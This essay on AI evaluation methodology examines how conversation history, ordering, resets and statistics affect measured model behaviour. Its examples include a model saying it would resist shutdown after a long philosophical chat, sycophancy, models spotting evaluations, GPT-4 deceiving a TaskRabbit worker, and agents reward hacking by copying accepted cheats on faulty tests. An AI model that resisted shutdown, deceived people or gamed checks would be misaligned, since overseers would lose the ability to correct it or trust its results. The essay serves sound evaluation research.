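Balancing fails when carryover depends on the specific pair of questions. Suppose that the shutdown rating rises by 6 points when the shutdown question directly follows the deletion question, and that nothing else carries over. This happens only in conversation 4, so the four shutdown ratings are 2, 2, 2 and 8. Their average is 3.5, while deletion stays at 3, so the model seems to object more to shutdown than to deletion even though its cold ratings have the opposite order. Reporting the four ratings separately would reveal the problem.

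The square also balances only the order of adjacent questions. Shutdown comes two places after deletion and two places after repetitive work, but never two places after retraining. Running all 24 orders would fix this and would add little work with four short questions.

An average over orders can also make a model look neutral when its answer doesn't depend on the options. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and swapped the labels A and B in half of the 40 runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with each labeling, so it chose each option half the time, as a model with no preference would.

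Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this pattern in GPT-4o as a way of expressing indifference, and sometimes it may be. But in Opus, the pattern depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Opus mostly gave the same letter under both labelings in 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription command-line program, 39% through the developer interface, and 22% with reasoning turned on. An indifferent model would do so in about 34% by chance alone. Opus's choices also became much more one-sided once the researchers stopped using the command-line program, so some of its apparent neutrality came from the setup. Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model sticks to one letter alongside any averaged score.

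### Washout

Medical researchers have the same problem in crossover trials, in which each patient takes several treatments in sequence. They often use balanced squares like the one above, called Williams designs after a 1949 paper. They also add a washout period between treatments so that the earlier drug can leave the body. After five half-lives, about 3% of it remains. Even a long washout can fail, because a treatment may have lasting effects and the illness may change during the washout.

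Starting a new context removes the effects of the earlier conversation, unless the system stores memories. If ChatGPT's memory is on, asking it about deletion in one chat and shutdown in the next may be closer to holding one conversation than two independent ones. A coding assistant that saves notes needs an empty notes folder as well as a new context.

For an evaluator who only wants to compare answers given without earlier questions in the context, starting a new context for every question is simpler than using a Latin square. The square is useful when questions have to share a conversation. For example, companies that use models as judges often put many items through one conversation because it is cheaper, and an evaluator may want to know how the model behaves in that setting.

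### Histories to compare with

A washout removes the effect of the conversation but doesn't show which part of it mattered. To find out, the evaluator can put other histories before the same question. The rates in this table are invented:

| History before the shutdown question | "I would resist" | Explanation that the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | |
| The original forty turns | 2.0% | |
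| An unrelated conversation of equal length | 0.3% | Any long conversation has this effect |
| Forty turns arguing that an AI should accept shutdown | 0.4% | Any talk about AI and survival has this effect |
| The user's original messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 0.8% | The user's messages are enough |

The unrelated conversation raises the rate only slightly, so length explains little of the increase to 2.0%. The opposing conversation on the same topic also has little effect, so the side the original conversation took must matter. The user's messages alone produce a rate of 0.8%. The remaining 1.2 points depend on the model's earlier replies, and Turn Surgery could show which ones.

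Each comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 1,000 runs per condition, the difference between 2.0% and 0.4% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference between 0.3% and 0.4% would be too small to distinguish from chance.

Conversations with the same number of turns can still differ in the amount of text. Temkit compared 50 earlier judgments, half "yes" and half "no", with 50 trivia questions such as the capital of France. On code reviews, GPT-4.1 Nano's answers shifted by 30 percentage points after the judgments and by 5 after the trivia. Llama 3.2 3B's answers shifted by 45 and 18 points. A trivia question is much shorter than a piece of code, so length may explain part of the gap.

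Li and colleagues note that their longer placeholder, a repeated "Acknowledged", controls only for length. Huang and colleagues replaced prose with Wikipedia passages and code with random Python code. For the shutdown question, the best match would probably be a real forty-turn conversation about gardening, cut to the same number of tokens, because it also has the normal back-and-forth of a chat.

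An opposing history can overturn a conclusion that seems obvious. Temkit measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B would approve a piece of code, which was 13% and 14% when they judged it alone. After a history made up mostly of "yes" answers, it rose. With only that result, one would conclude that the models were copying their earlier answers. But it also rose after a history made up mostly of "no" answers, so copying can't be the whole explanation. (For the full set of models, the paper's formula and its text imply opposite directions for some of the shifts, so their sizes are more informative than their signs.)

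A single measurement at the end of each history can still mislead. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered three open models and the users they talked to toward the same or opposing values. The models' expressed values often changed between the first and last turn even when nobody steered the assistant, so an unsteered conversation is a necessary comparison. In one steered condition, two of the three models expressed the intended value strongly at first and then much less, well before the end. Averaging over the whole conversation made this brief effect look lasting. Asking the test question in copies of the conversation made at several points, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions, would distinguish the two.

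Researchers can also vary the conversation history and the style of questioning together. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes interviews with chatbots about their inner conflicts. The interviewer acted as a therapist or as someone collecting a life story, and was either warm or neutral. The researchers either kept each answer in the context or removed it before the next question. Over 200 sessions, those without history scored 96.4% as high as those with history on the themes the researchers were looking for. The questions therefore seem to have drawn out most of the pattern, although history clearly raised ChatGPT's score. Researchers who used only long therapy sessions could easily have attributed the whole pattern to the conversation.

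### Self-written and scripted histories

The assistant's turns in a conversation history can come from the model being tested, from an evaluator's script or from another model. Turns the tested model wrote itself are the most realistic, but they differ from run to run. A script is the same for every model, but a model may not treat scripted statements as it would treat its own.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models on harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option into the model's side of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference. When the researchers asked whether someone had inserted the text, the model identified 9% to 35%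 of the opposing passages as inserted, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written.

Across models, recognizing the inserted text and returning to the usual answer had a correlation of only 0.08. An unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether the model returned to its usual answer. So a model may discard a scripted statement without showing that it noticed anything odd. If a script has the assistant agree at turn 20 that projects give it a reason to exist, and the model then accepts shutdown at turn 40, the evaluator can't conclude that a sincere agreement would have had no effect.

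Wang and colleagues also used transcripts in which an assistant had already begun to misbehave, as some safety tests do. Opus 4.5 said that it hadn't written the earlier turns in 88% of cases. The researchers had no transcripts of such misbehavior that Opus 4.5 had written itself to compare with, so it may have denied writing the turns just because they showed bad conduct. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from a different model. Claude mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially.

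A scripted conversation is sometimes a good substitute for one in which the model writes its own replies. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a scripted conversation about consciousness changed a model's internal representation of which statements are factual. When the researchers sent nearly the same user messages and let the model write its own replies, the internal changes were similar. This evidence comes from one conversation and concerns internal activity, so it doesn't show that the model's answers would also match.

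A practical compromise is to let the model write its replies once, save the conversation, and use that fixed text in all later runs. The evaluator can then swap histories between models. In this invented example, models A and B have each replied to the same twenty user messages, and each then answers the shutdown question after both histories:

| | After A's history | After B's history |
|---|---|---|
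| Model A says it would resist | 6% | 2% |
| Model B says it would resist | 5% | 1% |

If each model answered only after its own history, A would say it would resist five points more often than B. The swap shows that four of those points depend on the history and one on the model that gives the final answer. The four points are still evidence about A, because A's weights produced its side of that history. They suggest that A differs from B mainly in how it conducts the conversation, and much less in how it answers the final question.

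### Counting conversations instead of turns

Each reply in a conversation depends on the ones before it, so a long conversation provides fewer independent observations than it has replies. If a model is unusually defiant at turn 12, it will probably still be defiant at turn 13, and the second reply adds little new information.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, adapts a correction from climate science. If n turns each get a score, and ρ is the correlation between one turn's score and the next, the effective number of observations is

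$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, 200 turns are equivalent to 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22, independent turns. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.15 with some feature of the conversation, such as whether the user has just mentioned survival. With 200 independent turns, the p-value would be 0.034, which most researchers would call significant. With 22, it is 0.51, so there is hardly any evidence that the same correlation isn't due to chance.

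Schessl applied corrections of this kind to 202 conversations between people and chatbots. Of 81 associations that looked significant when every turn counted separately, 34 disappeared. In held-out data, 57% of the surviving associations appeared again, compared with 30% of those that had disappeared, so the corrections do seem to remove mostly false findings. However, all 202 conversations came from only five people, and the corrections don't account for the fact that conversations with the same person may resemble each other.

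The formula measures how much information the turns provide about the conversations they came from. For a claim about philosophical conversations in general, the unit of analysis is the conversation, because all the turns in a conversation share one opening and one user. Even 1,000 replays of the same 40 turns count as one conversation, since they give a precise rate for that history but don't show how much the rate varies between histories. Fifty different conversations of 20 turns each would be far more useful for such a claim than five of 200.

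Schessl's other correction respects this unit. It works as follows:

1. From k conversations, draw k at random, with repeats allowed, and keep all the turns of each one together.
2. Calculate the result from this new set.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and see how much the result varies.

Scores cluster by test question in the same way. Temkit's main analysis has 8,387 scores, but they cover only 63 questions, and scores on the same question tend to be similar. Temkit estimates that these scores carry about as much information as 870 independent ones.

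### What to report

Anyone who wants to check or repeat a result from a conversation needs at least the following information.

- History policy: what the model received at each turn, who wrote the assistant's replies, and what the system cut or summarized. Tannenbaum recommends recording the user's latest message, the user's earlier requests, and the assistant's replies with the system prompt as three separate items. The policy should also cover earlier reasoning, which some providers remove. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, removed it from tasks that took several turns. One model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, and another's rose by 3.9.
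- Order: every order of items and options that the evaluator used, with separate results for each.
- Memory settings: whether the system could use earlier chats, saved notes or custom instructions.
- Model version: the exact identifier, the date, and whether the requests went through an app or the developer interface. A name such as "deepseek-chat" can point to a different model a few months later.
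- Sampling settings: the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the length limit and the number of repeats for each context.
- Number of independent conversations: the count for each condition, given separately from the number of turns and the number of replays.

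## Repeating a finding in a fresh context

Replaying the forty turns measures how often that conversation leads the model to say it would resist shutdown. The people who shared the transcript claimed more broadly that the model wants to survive. If it does, it should also say it would resist shutdown without any philosophy beforehand. A cold replication checks this by taking a behavior first seen in a warm context and testing for it in many cold ones. The name isn't standard, and researchers also call much the same practice a fresh-context probe, a reset condition or a clean baseline.

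### The procedure

1. State the finding before testing it, along with the result that would count against it. Here the finding could be "asked whether it would resist being shut down tonight, the model says yes".
2. Write a version of the question that needs no history. The shutdown question already works alone, but "And would you act on that?" would not.
3. Ask it in many independent contexts, with memory off and the same model version, system prompt and settings as before.
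4. Hide the condition from whoever scores the answers. This takes some editing, because a phrase like "as we discussed" gives a warm answer away.
5. Run the warm conversation again in the same period, and compare the two rates.

*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tests whether a claim's degree of certainty survives when a model compresses its memories. Its main result rested on fifty claims written after an initial ten had shown no effect, so the finding needed a fresh test. The study registered two rules before running it. A p-value of 0.05 or more would mean the effect had not replicated, and an average effect outside 8 to 25 points would mean the predicted size was wrong. The new effect was 15.6 points, with 38 claims in the predicted direction and one against. The rules left little room to reinterpret a bad result, but the same author wrote the old and new claims, which is a weakness.

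The fifth step matters because results can shift between rounds of testing. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to abandon correct factual answers and then asked the questions again. With the whole conversation in its context, Llama 3.2 3B answered 7 of 46 questions correctly in one round and 16 of the 46 in a later round, after the researchers had corrected some details of the setup. Repeated runs within the later round gave identical results. An evaluator who compared new cold runs with old warm ones could mistake a change between rounds for an effect of the conversation.

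### Chatbots as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026, includes a large experiment of this kind. Chatbots playing therapy clients had described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. A long, intimate conversation might have produced these stories, with each answer supplying material for the next.

The researchers ran 200 sessions with two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini. They ran 25 sessions in each of eight conditions, which combined the two roles, the two levels of warmth and the two kinds of history (one continuous conversation or a new chat for each question). Every session used the same questions in the same order, including "If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?" The researchers turned memory off, hid the conditions during scoring, and counted how many of eleven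 themes, such as shame or fear of replacement, each answer contained.

The table gives the differences in themes per session as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation rather than new chats | +0.13 | −0.15 to 0.41 |
| Therapy client rather than interview subject | +0.50 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
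| Warm rather than restrained interviewer | −0.27 | −0.55 to 0.01 |

Sessions split into new chats kept 96.4% of the themes. The role made a clearer difference than the history did. Warmth had little effect on average, but it reduced Gemini's themes sharply (−2.31).

The average effect of history was small, but it changed over the session. The count rose by 0.044 themes per question in continuous conversations and fell by 0.037 across the new chats. The new chats had no shared history, so their decline must come from the questions. Between the first question and the tenth, the continuous conversations gained about 0.7 themes relative to the new chats. Since the totals were nearly equal, history probably lowered the count in some of the early answers. The effect also differed between products. Only one version of Grok showed a clear increase over whole sessions, while ChatGPT's clear increase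 came in its answer to the last question.

The paper emphasizes the first answers, which averaged 2.33 themes in both conditions. This average matters because it is well above zero. The match between conditions was expected, since neither had any conversation history at the first question.

This is good evidence that the themes can appear without a long conversation, but much weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema". Every new chat still opened with the role instructions, which cast the chatbot as the client in the therapy version, and the questions were about fears, failures and an inner critic. Some of the themes, such as training and limits, would also appear in an accurate answer to a question about a model's "earliest days".

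A separate experiment in the same paper shows how much the setup can affect the result. After 100 interviews in four styles, the chatbots filled in a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. They averaged 13.1 after a warm therapy interview and 0.04 after a neutral one, although they recognized the questionnaire every time. Themes of training and constraint appeared in both interviews. Someone who repeated the therapy interview in new chats, with the warm instructions at the top of each, might well reproduce the anxiety and conclude that it was a disposition of the model. Before repeating a finding in a fresh context, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether the setup is part of the finding or should be removed with the rest of the history.

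### No cases in 200 runs

Suppose an evaluator asks the shutdown question in 200 new contexts, and the model never says it would resist. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small drug trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless just because nobody in the trial had a bad reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n. For n = 200, this gives 1.5%.

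If the true rate were 0.1%, the figure for the invented model, 200 runs would produce no cases 82% of the time, so finding none can't show that the model never says it would resist. At a true rate of 2%, the figure after forty turns, this would happen only 1.8% of the time. So if the evaluator already knows that the warm rate is about 2%, finding no cases in the cold runs is good evidence that the conversation raised it.

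The evaluator may have only a rough estimate of how often the answer appears after the long conversation. Suppose it appears in four of 200 replays of that conversation and in none of 200 runs in a fresh context. If the conversation had no effect, all four cases would still fall among the replays about 6% of the time. Two hundred runs of each kind are too few to settle whether such a rare answer depends on the conversation history.

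Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cold runs with no cases. If users of a popular product ask a question a million times, a bound of 1.5% still allows 15,000 alarming answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the gap between testing and deployment by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the behavior. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which lets them forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

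The formula also assumes independent trials. Two hundred requests with identical wording at temperature 0 are close to one trial. Twenty wordings run ten times each may amount to only twenty trials if every wording either always or never produces the answer, and the bound would then be 13.9%.

### Why striking transcripts shrink

People notice and share the most surprising transcripts, and surprising results are usually partly due to luck. If an evaluator tries 50 scenarios ten times each, and the model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each run, there is a 97% chance that at least one scenario will show misbehavior in three or more of its ten runs. The evaluator then reports a rate of 30% or higher for that scenario. When someone else repeats it, the rate falls to about 10%, even though there was no conversation in which the model could have drifted.

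The drop in delusional replies when Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same messages again is probably a real case of this. The conversation histories were unchanged, so lost context can't explain the drop.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such moments but did not work out how often fitting combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

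Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a striking example also report how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances, though they don't conclude that scheming is unlikely. For the shutdown transcript, the circumstances include a user who spent twenty messages on survival and identity.

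### What a failed replication shows

A low cold rate by itself can't distinguish an effect of the conversation from a lucky first result. The warm reruns can. Suppose an evaluator first saw a behavior in 30% of runs after some history:

| Warm reruns | Cold runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | The behavior doesn't depend on this history |
| 30% | 2% | The history produces most of it |
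| 10% | 10% | The first result was partly luck, and the history has little effect |
| 10% | 2% | The first result was partly luck, but the history has an effect |

In the second row, the results contradict the claim that the model generally behaves this way but support the claim that it does so after this history. The transcript was real, and other users who have similar conversations may see the same behavior. The tendency could also still be in the weights despite the low cold rate. A trained disclaimer at the start of a chat could be hiding it, as in the earlier example of a model that drops its disclaimer after twenty relaxed turns.

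A replication can also fail for mundane reasons, such as the format of an answer. When Dutta and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B questions in a new context, their grader marked eight answers wrong. Three of the eight contained the correct answer, but in a full sentence instead of the short value the grader required. Reading the failed answers before interpreting them can catch such errors.

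If the model also says in new contexts that it would resist shutdown, that shows only that the original conversation isn't needed to produce the answer. The model might still be repeating a familiar line from science fiction, and it might not resist when someone actually tries to shut it down.

### What counts as a reset

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can save effort by staying in the same chat and telling the model to forget what came before. A simulated user pushed a model with growing insistence toward a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways. Seven open models each answered 500 questions from each of two collections, giving 14 pairs of model and collection.

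Shnaidman calls the lasting influence sycophancy hysteresis. In physics, hysteresis is what leaves iron magnetized after the magnet is gone. If w is the wrong answer the user argued for, the measure is

$$\Delta = p(w \mid \text{after the reset}) - p(w \mid \text{no pressure at all})$$

A full recovery makes Δ zero. Shnaidman counted a pair as restored if Δ was within 0.025 of zero on average and four other measures, including accuracy, were also close to normal.

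| What followed the pressure | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore it | 2 |
| The user admits being wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about it | 2 |
| The model has to check its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the factual task replaces it | 12 |
| The software cuts out the pressure | 14 |
| The question comes in a new context | 14 |

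The old text stays in the context in the first four rows and changes or disappears in the others. The last two results are close to guaranteed, because removing the pressure leaves almost the same text as in the no-pressure comparison. The useful finding is that instructions alone were rarely enough.

Under the strict cutoff, instructions look more uniformly ineffective than they were. For Qwen2.5-14B on one collection, pressure raised the probability of the wrong answer from 7.6% to 93.3%, and a simple request to ignore the pressure lowered it to 11.3%. The cutoff counts this as a failure, although the request undid about 96% of the effect. For Mistral 7B on the other collection, the same request lowered the probability only from 91.5% to 75.0%, compared with 9.1% without pressure. All seven models are small and fairly old, and newer ones may follow such requests better.

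Cutting only part of the history didn't eliminate the effect either. In five pairs with large lasting effects, the average Δ was 0.46 with all the pressure in place, 0.41 without the most insistent turn, and 0.28 without the two most insistent turns. It reached zero only when all the pressure was removed. Deleting the last few turns of the shutdown conversation would therefore not create a cold condition.

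*When AI Takes the Couch* includes a version of this test with open-ended answers. Halfway through some therapy sessions, the interviewer told the chatbot to answer as if it had no access to the earlier turns, which were still in its context. The number of themes per answer then fell by 0.67 on average, and Gemini accounted for much of the change. In other sessions, the interviewer gave a corrected account of the chatbot, without shame or punishment, and the number of themes did not detectably decrease. That message may have been less effective because it repeated the words it was supposed to remove.

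Automatic compaction isn't a dependable reset either, as Ding and colleagues found with coding sessions. Shnaidman's summaries probably did better because they were designed to leave out the user's arguments, which an ordinary summary may keep. A cold replication needs a new context with none of the old text and no stored memory of it.

Dutta and colleagues call a new context a composite reset because it removes the user's pressure, the model's own mistaken answer, and everything else in the conversation at once. In their later round, Llama 3.2 3B answered 41 of 46 questions correctly in a new context, 42 when the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, and 16 after the full conversation. So for this model, the harm came from the content of the conversation rather than the mere presence of a history. Repeating a test in a new context can show that the history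 mattered, but finding which part was responsible requires editing the history in this way.

### Is an empty context neutral?

One objection is that a fresh context is just another context and reveals no more about the model than any other. Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026), an opinion piece by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, makes this argument with an example. A model asked in an empty chat which web framework to use will probably say React, but in a project full of files for Svelte, a rival framework, it will say Svelte. Mastykarz compares the first question to asking people for their favorite restaurant in a city they have never visited, and concludes that the answer measures nothing about the model.

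Trhlik and colleagues describe their neutral prompt as a context of its own, which drew formal, essay-like reasoning from the models. Adding neutral text is therefore not obviously a better baseline than adding none. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a neutral passage about work made models 7.9 percentage points more likely to choose remote work than no passage did. The 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 16.6, so the true effect could be zero. Unrelated passages changed choices on three topics by less than 2 points on average.

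Tests in empty chats are still useful for predicting how a model will behave in other empty chats. If it recommends React in nearly every new chat, it will probably recommend React to the next person who opens one. It would be a mistake to extend that prediction to someone with a folder of Svelte files, or to extend the shutdown answer from the philosophy conversation to everyone else.

A cold replication also doesn't need a neutral baseline, because it tests whether a behavior requires a particular history, and any context without that history can help test this. The empty context is convenient because other researchers can reproduce it exactly. An evaluator who worries that it is unusual can add a few other cold versions, such as one with the product's normal system prompt. If the shutdown answer is equally rare in all of them, the choice of baseline made little difference.

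### Does a bare question look like a test?

Few people open a chat by asking a model whether it would resist shutdown, and a model that treats the question as a test may answer more carefully than usual. If so, a low rate of the behavior in a fresh context would reflect that caution as well as the lack of earlier conversation.

Models can often recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also labeled transcripts from common benchmarks as tests most of the time.

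The study measured an ability the models showed when asked. It did not test whether they think about tests unprompted or change their answers because of them. Summerfield and colleagues add that sorting other people's transcripts is different from recognizing one's own situation. Some of the apparent skill may also come from formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work in which standard methods for detecting evaluation awareness inside a model mainly detected the prompt's format, though a better design still found a real signal.

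In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that models showed different gender bias when prompts made the testing context or the focus on gender more obvious. Multiple-choice formats tended to exaggerate the bias compared with measurements of token probabilities. This makes the objection plausible for shutdown questions, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it assumes nothing is at stake.

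An evaluator can check whether the model recognizes the question as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute compared test scenarios with records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, to see whether models could tell tests from real tasks. For the shutdown question, an evaluator could write several opening messages, some bare and some more natural, such as one from an office manager who is about to cancel the company's chatbot and wonders how it would react. Separate copies of the model could then rate how much each message looks like a test. If the answer is no more common after the natural messages than after the bare ones, test recognition probably doesn't explain its low rate in fresh conversations. The copies should also rate the forty-turn conversation, since a long series of leading questions may look like a test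 too.

### Behavior that needs a history

Some questions make sense only after an earlier conversation. For its last question, *When AI Takes the Couch* asked the chatbot to return to "the earlier conversation" and say which themes kept repeating. In the new chats, which had no earlier conversation, answers to this question kept only 75.2% of the themes. The paper uses this figure to show that conversation history amplifies the themes, but some of the drop probably comes from asking about a conversation that never happened.

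Removing the conversation history can also remove good reasons for an answer. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy for models that had reversed an answer during a conversation. The software asked the same model the question in two new contexts, with different wordings, and used the new answer if the two answers matched. This reduced the number of persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate set of conversations, where the user had correctly pointed out a mistake, the number of right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none because the new contexts did not contain the correction.

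The evaluator can often put the material missing from a fresh context into the question itself. "Which one would you pick?" can be asked with the options listed, and a question about a dispute can include the evidence each side gave. This keeps the information but removes the order, the repetition and the model's own earlier commitments.

A single message in a fresh context can't reproduce behavior that consists of a response to a long exchange. If a model gives in after refusing the same request nine times, a message describing nine refusals is a different test. The evaluator should write new conversations with different users and requests, start each in a new context, and let the model refuse nine times in its own words before the user asks a tenth time. If the model gives in again, more than one transcript supports the finding, though it still applies only to conversations with that much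 pressure.

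## Which behavior safety claims should rest on

A model can accept shutdown in every fresh chat and still say it would resist after forty turns of philosophy. A company that calls the model safe because of the fresh chats and a critic who calls it dangerous because of the long ones may both have measured correctly. They disagree because "safe" can stand for at least four different claims:

- What training instilled: the weights give the model a particular disposition.
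- Frequency: harm occurs in a certain share of the conversations people have with the model.
- Reachability: at least one ordinary conversation, without tricks designed to defeat the model's safeguards, leads to harm.
- Recovery: once a conversation has gone wrong, the model returns to good behavior.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a result that supports one may say little about the others.

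| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What training instilled | Repeated runs in fixed contexts, with other models tested in the same contexts | One striking transcript |
| Frequency | A random sample of real conversations, or a simulation with a stated mix | Scores on deliberately difficult cases |
| Reachability | One ordinary conversation that leads to harm again when someone replays it | A low average rate, as evidence that harm can't be reached |
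| Recovery | Continuations of conversations that have already gone wrong | Tests that start from an empty context |

A single conversation is enough to show that a failure is reachable, but ruling this out is very hard. A series of runs without a failure only puts an upper bound on the failure rate in the condition tested, and that bound doesn't carry over to other conditions.

### Three tests of conversations about suicide

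Anthropic has run three tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. In the first, the model answers a single message with no history. In the second, it responds over several turns. In the third, it picks up partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, sometimes badly. Anthropic ran all three tests without a system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses.

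| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Test conversations of several turns | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Real conversations, continued | 36 | 73 | 91 |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 was only 1.4 points behind Opus 4.5 (both are now old models), but it was 30 points behind in the longer test conversations and 55 points behind when continuing real ones. An evaluator who saw only the single-message scores would have thought the two models almost equally safe.

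The drop from 98.6% to 86% for Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the longer test used different scenarios and checked more behaviors, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. A model could fail on some of these in its first reply. To isolate the effect of earlier turns, Anthropic would have to score replies to the same message by the same criteria, with and without those turns.

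Anthropic points out that the third test measures recovery. It starts from conversations that an older model may already have handled badly, and a newer model might rarely get into that position by itself. Suppose a model's own replies go wrong in a share w of conversations, and it recovers in a share r of those. The harm then continues in w(1 − r) of all conversations. With invented values for w, a model that goes wrong in 10% of conversations and recovers 91% of the time leaves 0.9% of them in a bad state. A model that goes wrong in only 1% and recovers 36% of the time leaves 0.64%. The third test doesn't measure w, so it can't show that the model with the much worse recovery score does less harm in this example.

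The test has a weakness even as a measure of recovery. Anthropic reasons that the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it hard to change direction. But Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 usually denies having written earlier turns in which an assistant misbehaves. If it also didn't treat the older models' replies as its own, it may have changed direction more easily than it would after its own mistakes.

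Anthropic's similar test for sycophancy shows how much a model's recovery can differ from its behavior in conversations it conducts from the start. In scenarios that an automated auditor played out over dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. When they continued older conversations, they corrected course in only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of cases, respectively. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, and Opus 4.5 did not necessarily fail in the other 90%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasized pushing back, which users can find excessive.

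### The case for cold behavior

Many published evaluations rest on answers to single questions in fresh contexts. The argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim about a model should describe what its weights contribute, because every user gets the same weights.
2. After a long conversation, an answer also reflects what the user said and what the model happened to say earlier.
3. A fresh context removes both influences.
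4. Anyone can recreate a fresh context exactly and put the same question to another model.
5. Claims about a model should therefore rest on its behavior in fresh contexts.

The first four steps are mostly right, although the wording of the question and the choice of instrument still affect the answer in a fresh context, as Hung's comparison of five instruments showed. The last step is the problem, because a saved conversation history is as repeatable as an empty one. An evaluator can give the same history to ten models, and any systematic difference between their next answers then comes from the models. The weights also shape the response to a long history, so the first step gives no reason to prefer the empty context.

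Every comparison between models should include results from an empty context. There is only one empty context, so evaluators can't choose it to favor a particular model, as they could by selecting conversation histories that make a competitor look bad. This advantage doesn't justify leaving out results from conversations with prior history.

### Cheating in teams of agents

The strongest evidence against relying on cold tests comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in how it grades the work. In 17 experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. When agents running GPT-5.6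 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then put the same model in teams of 4 or 16. The agents could open a shared file that showed each teammate's previous submission and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The file is part of the context, though not a conversation history, and the weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Nobody could have predicted the 94% rate from the 7% measured when the model worked alone.

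In a later experiment with three models, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 17 | 44 |
| One | 86 | 58 | 96 |
| Three | 94 | 68 | 100 |

GPT-4.1 looked like the safest of the three models when no cheat was in view, but it cheated far more often than GPT-5.6 Terra when one was. Each percentage comes from 78 agents, so the gap between 9% and 17% could be chance, but the gap between 86% and 58% almost certainly isn't. An evaluator who ranked the models by their behavior without a cheat in view would not have foreseen the larger gap.

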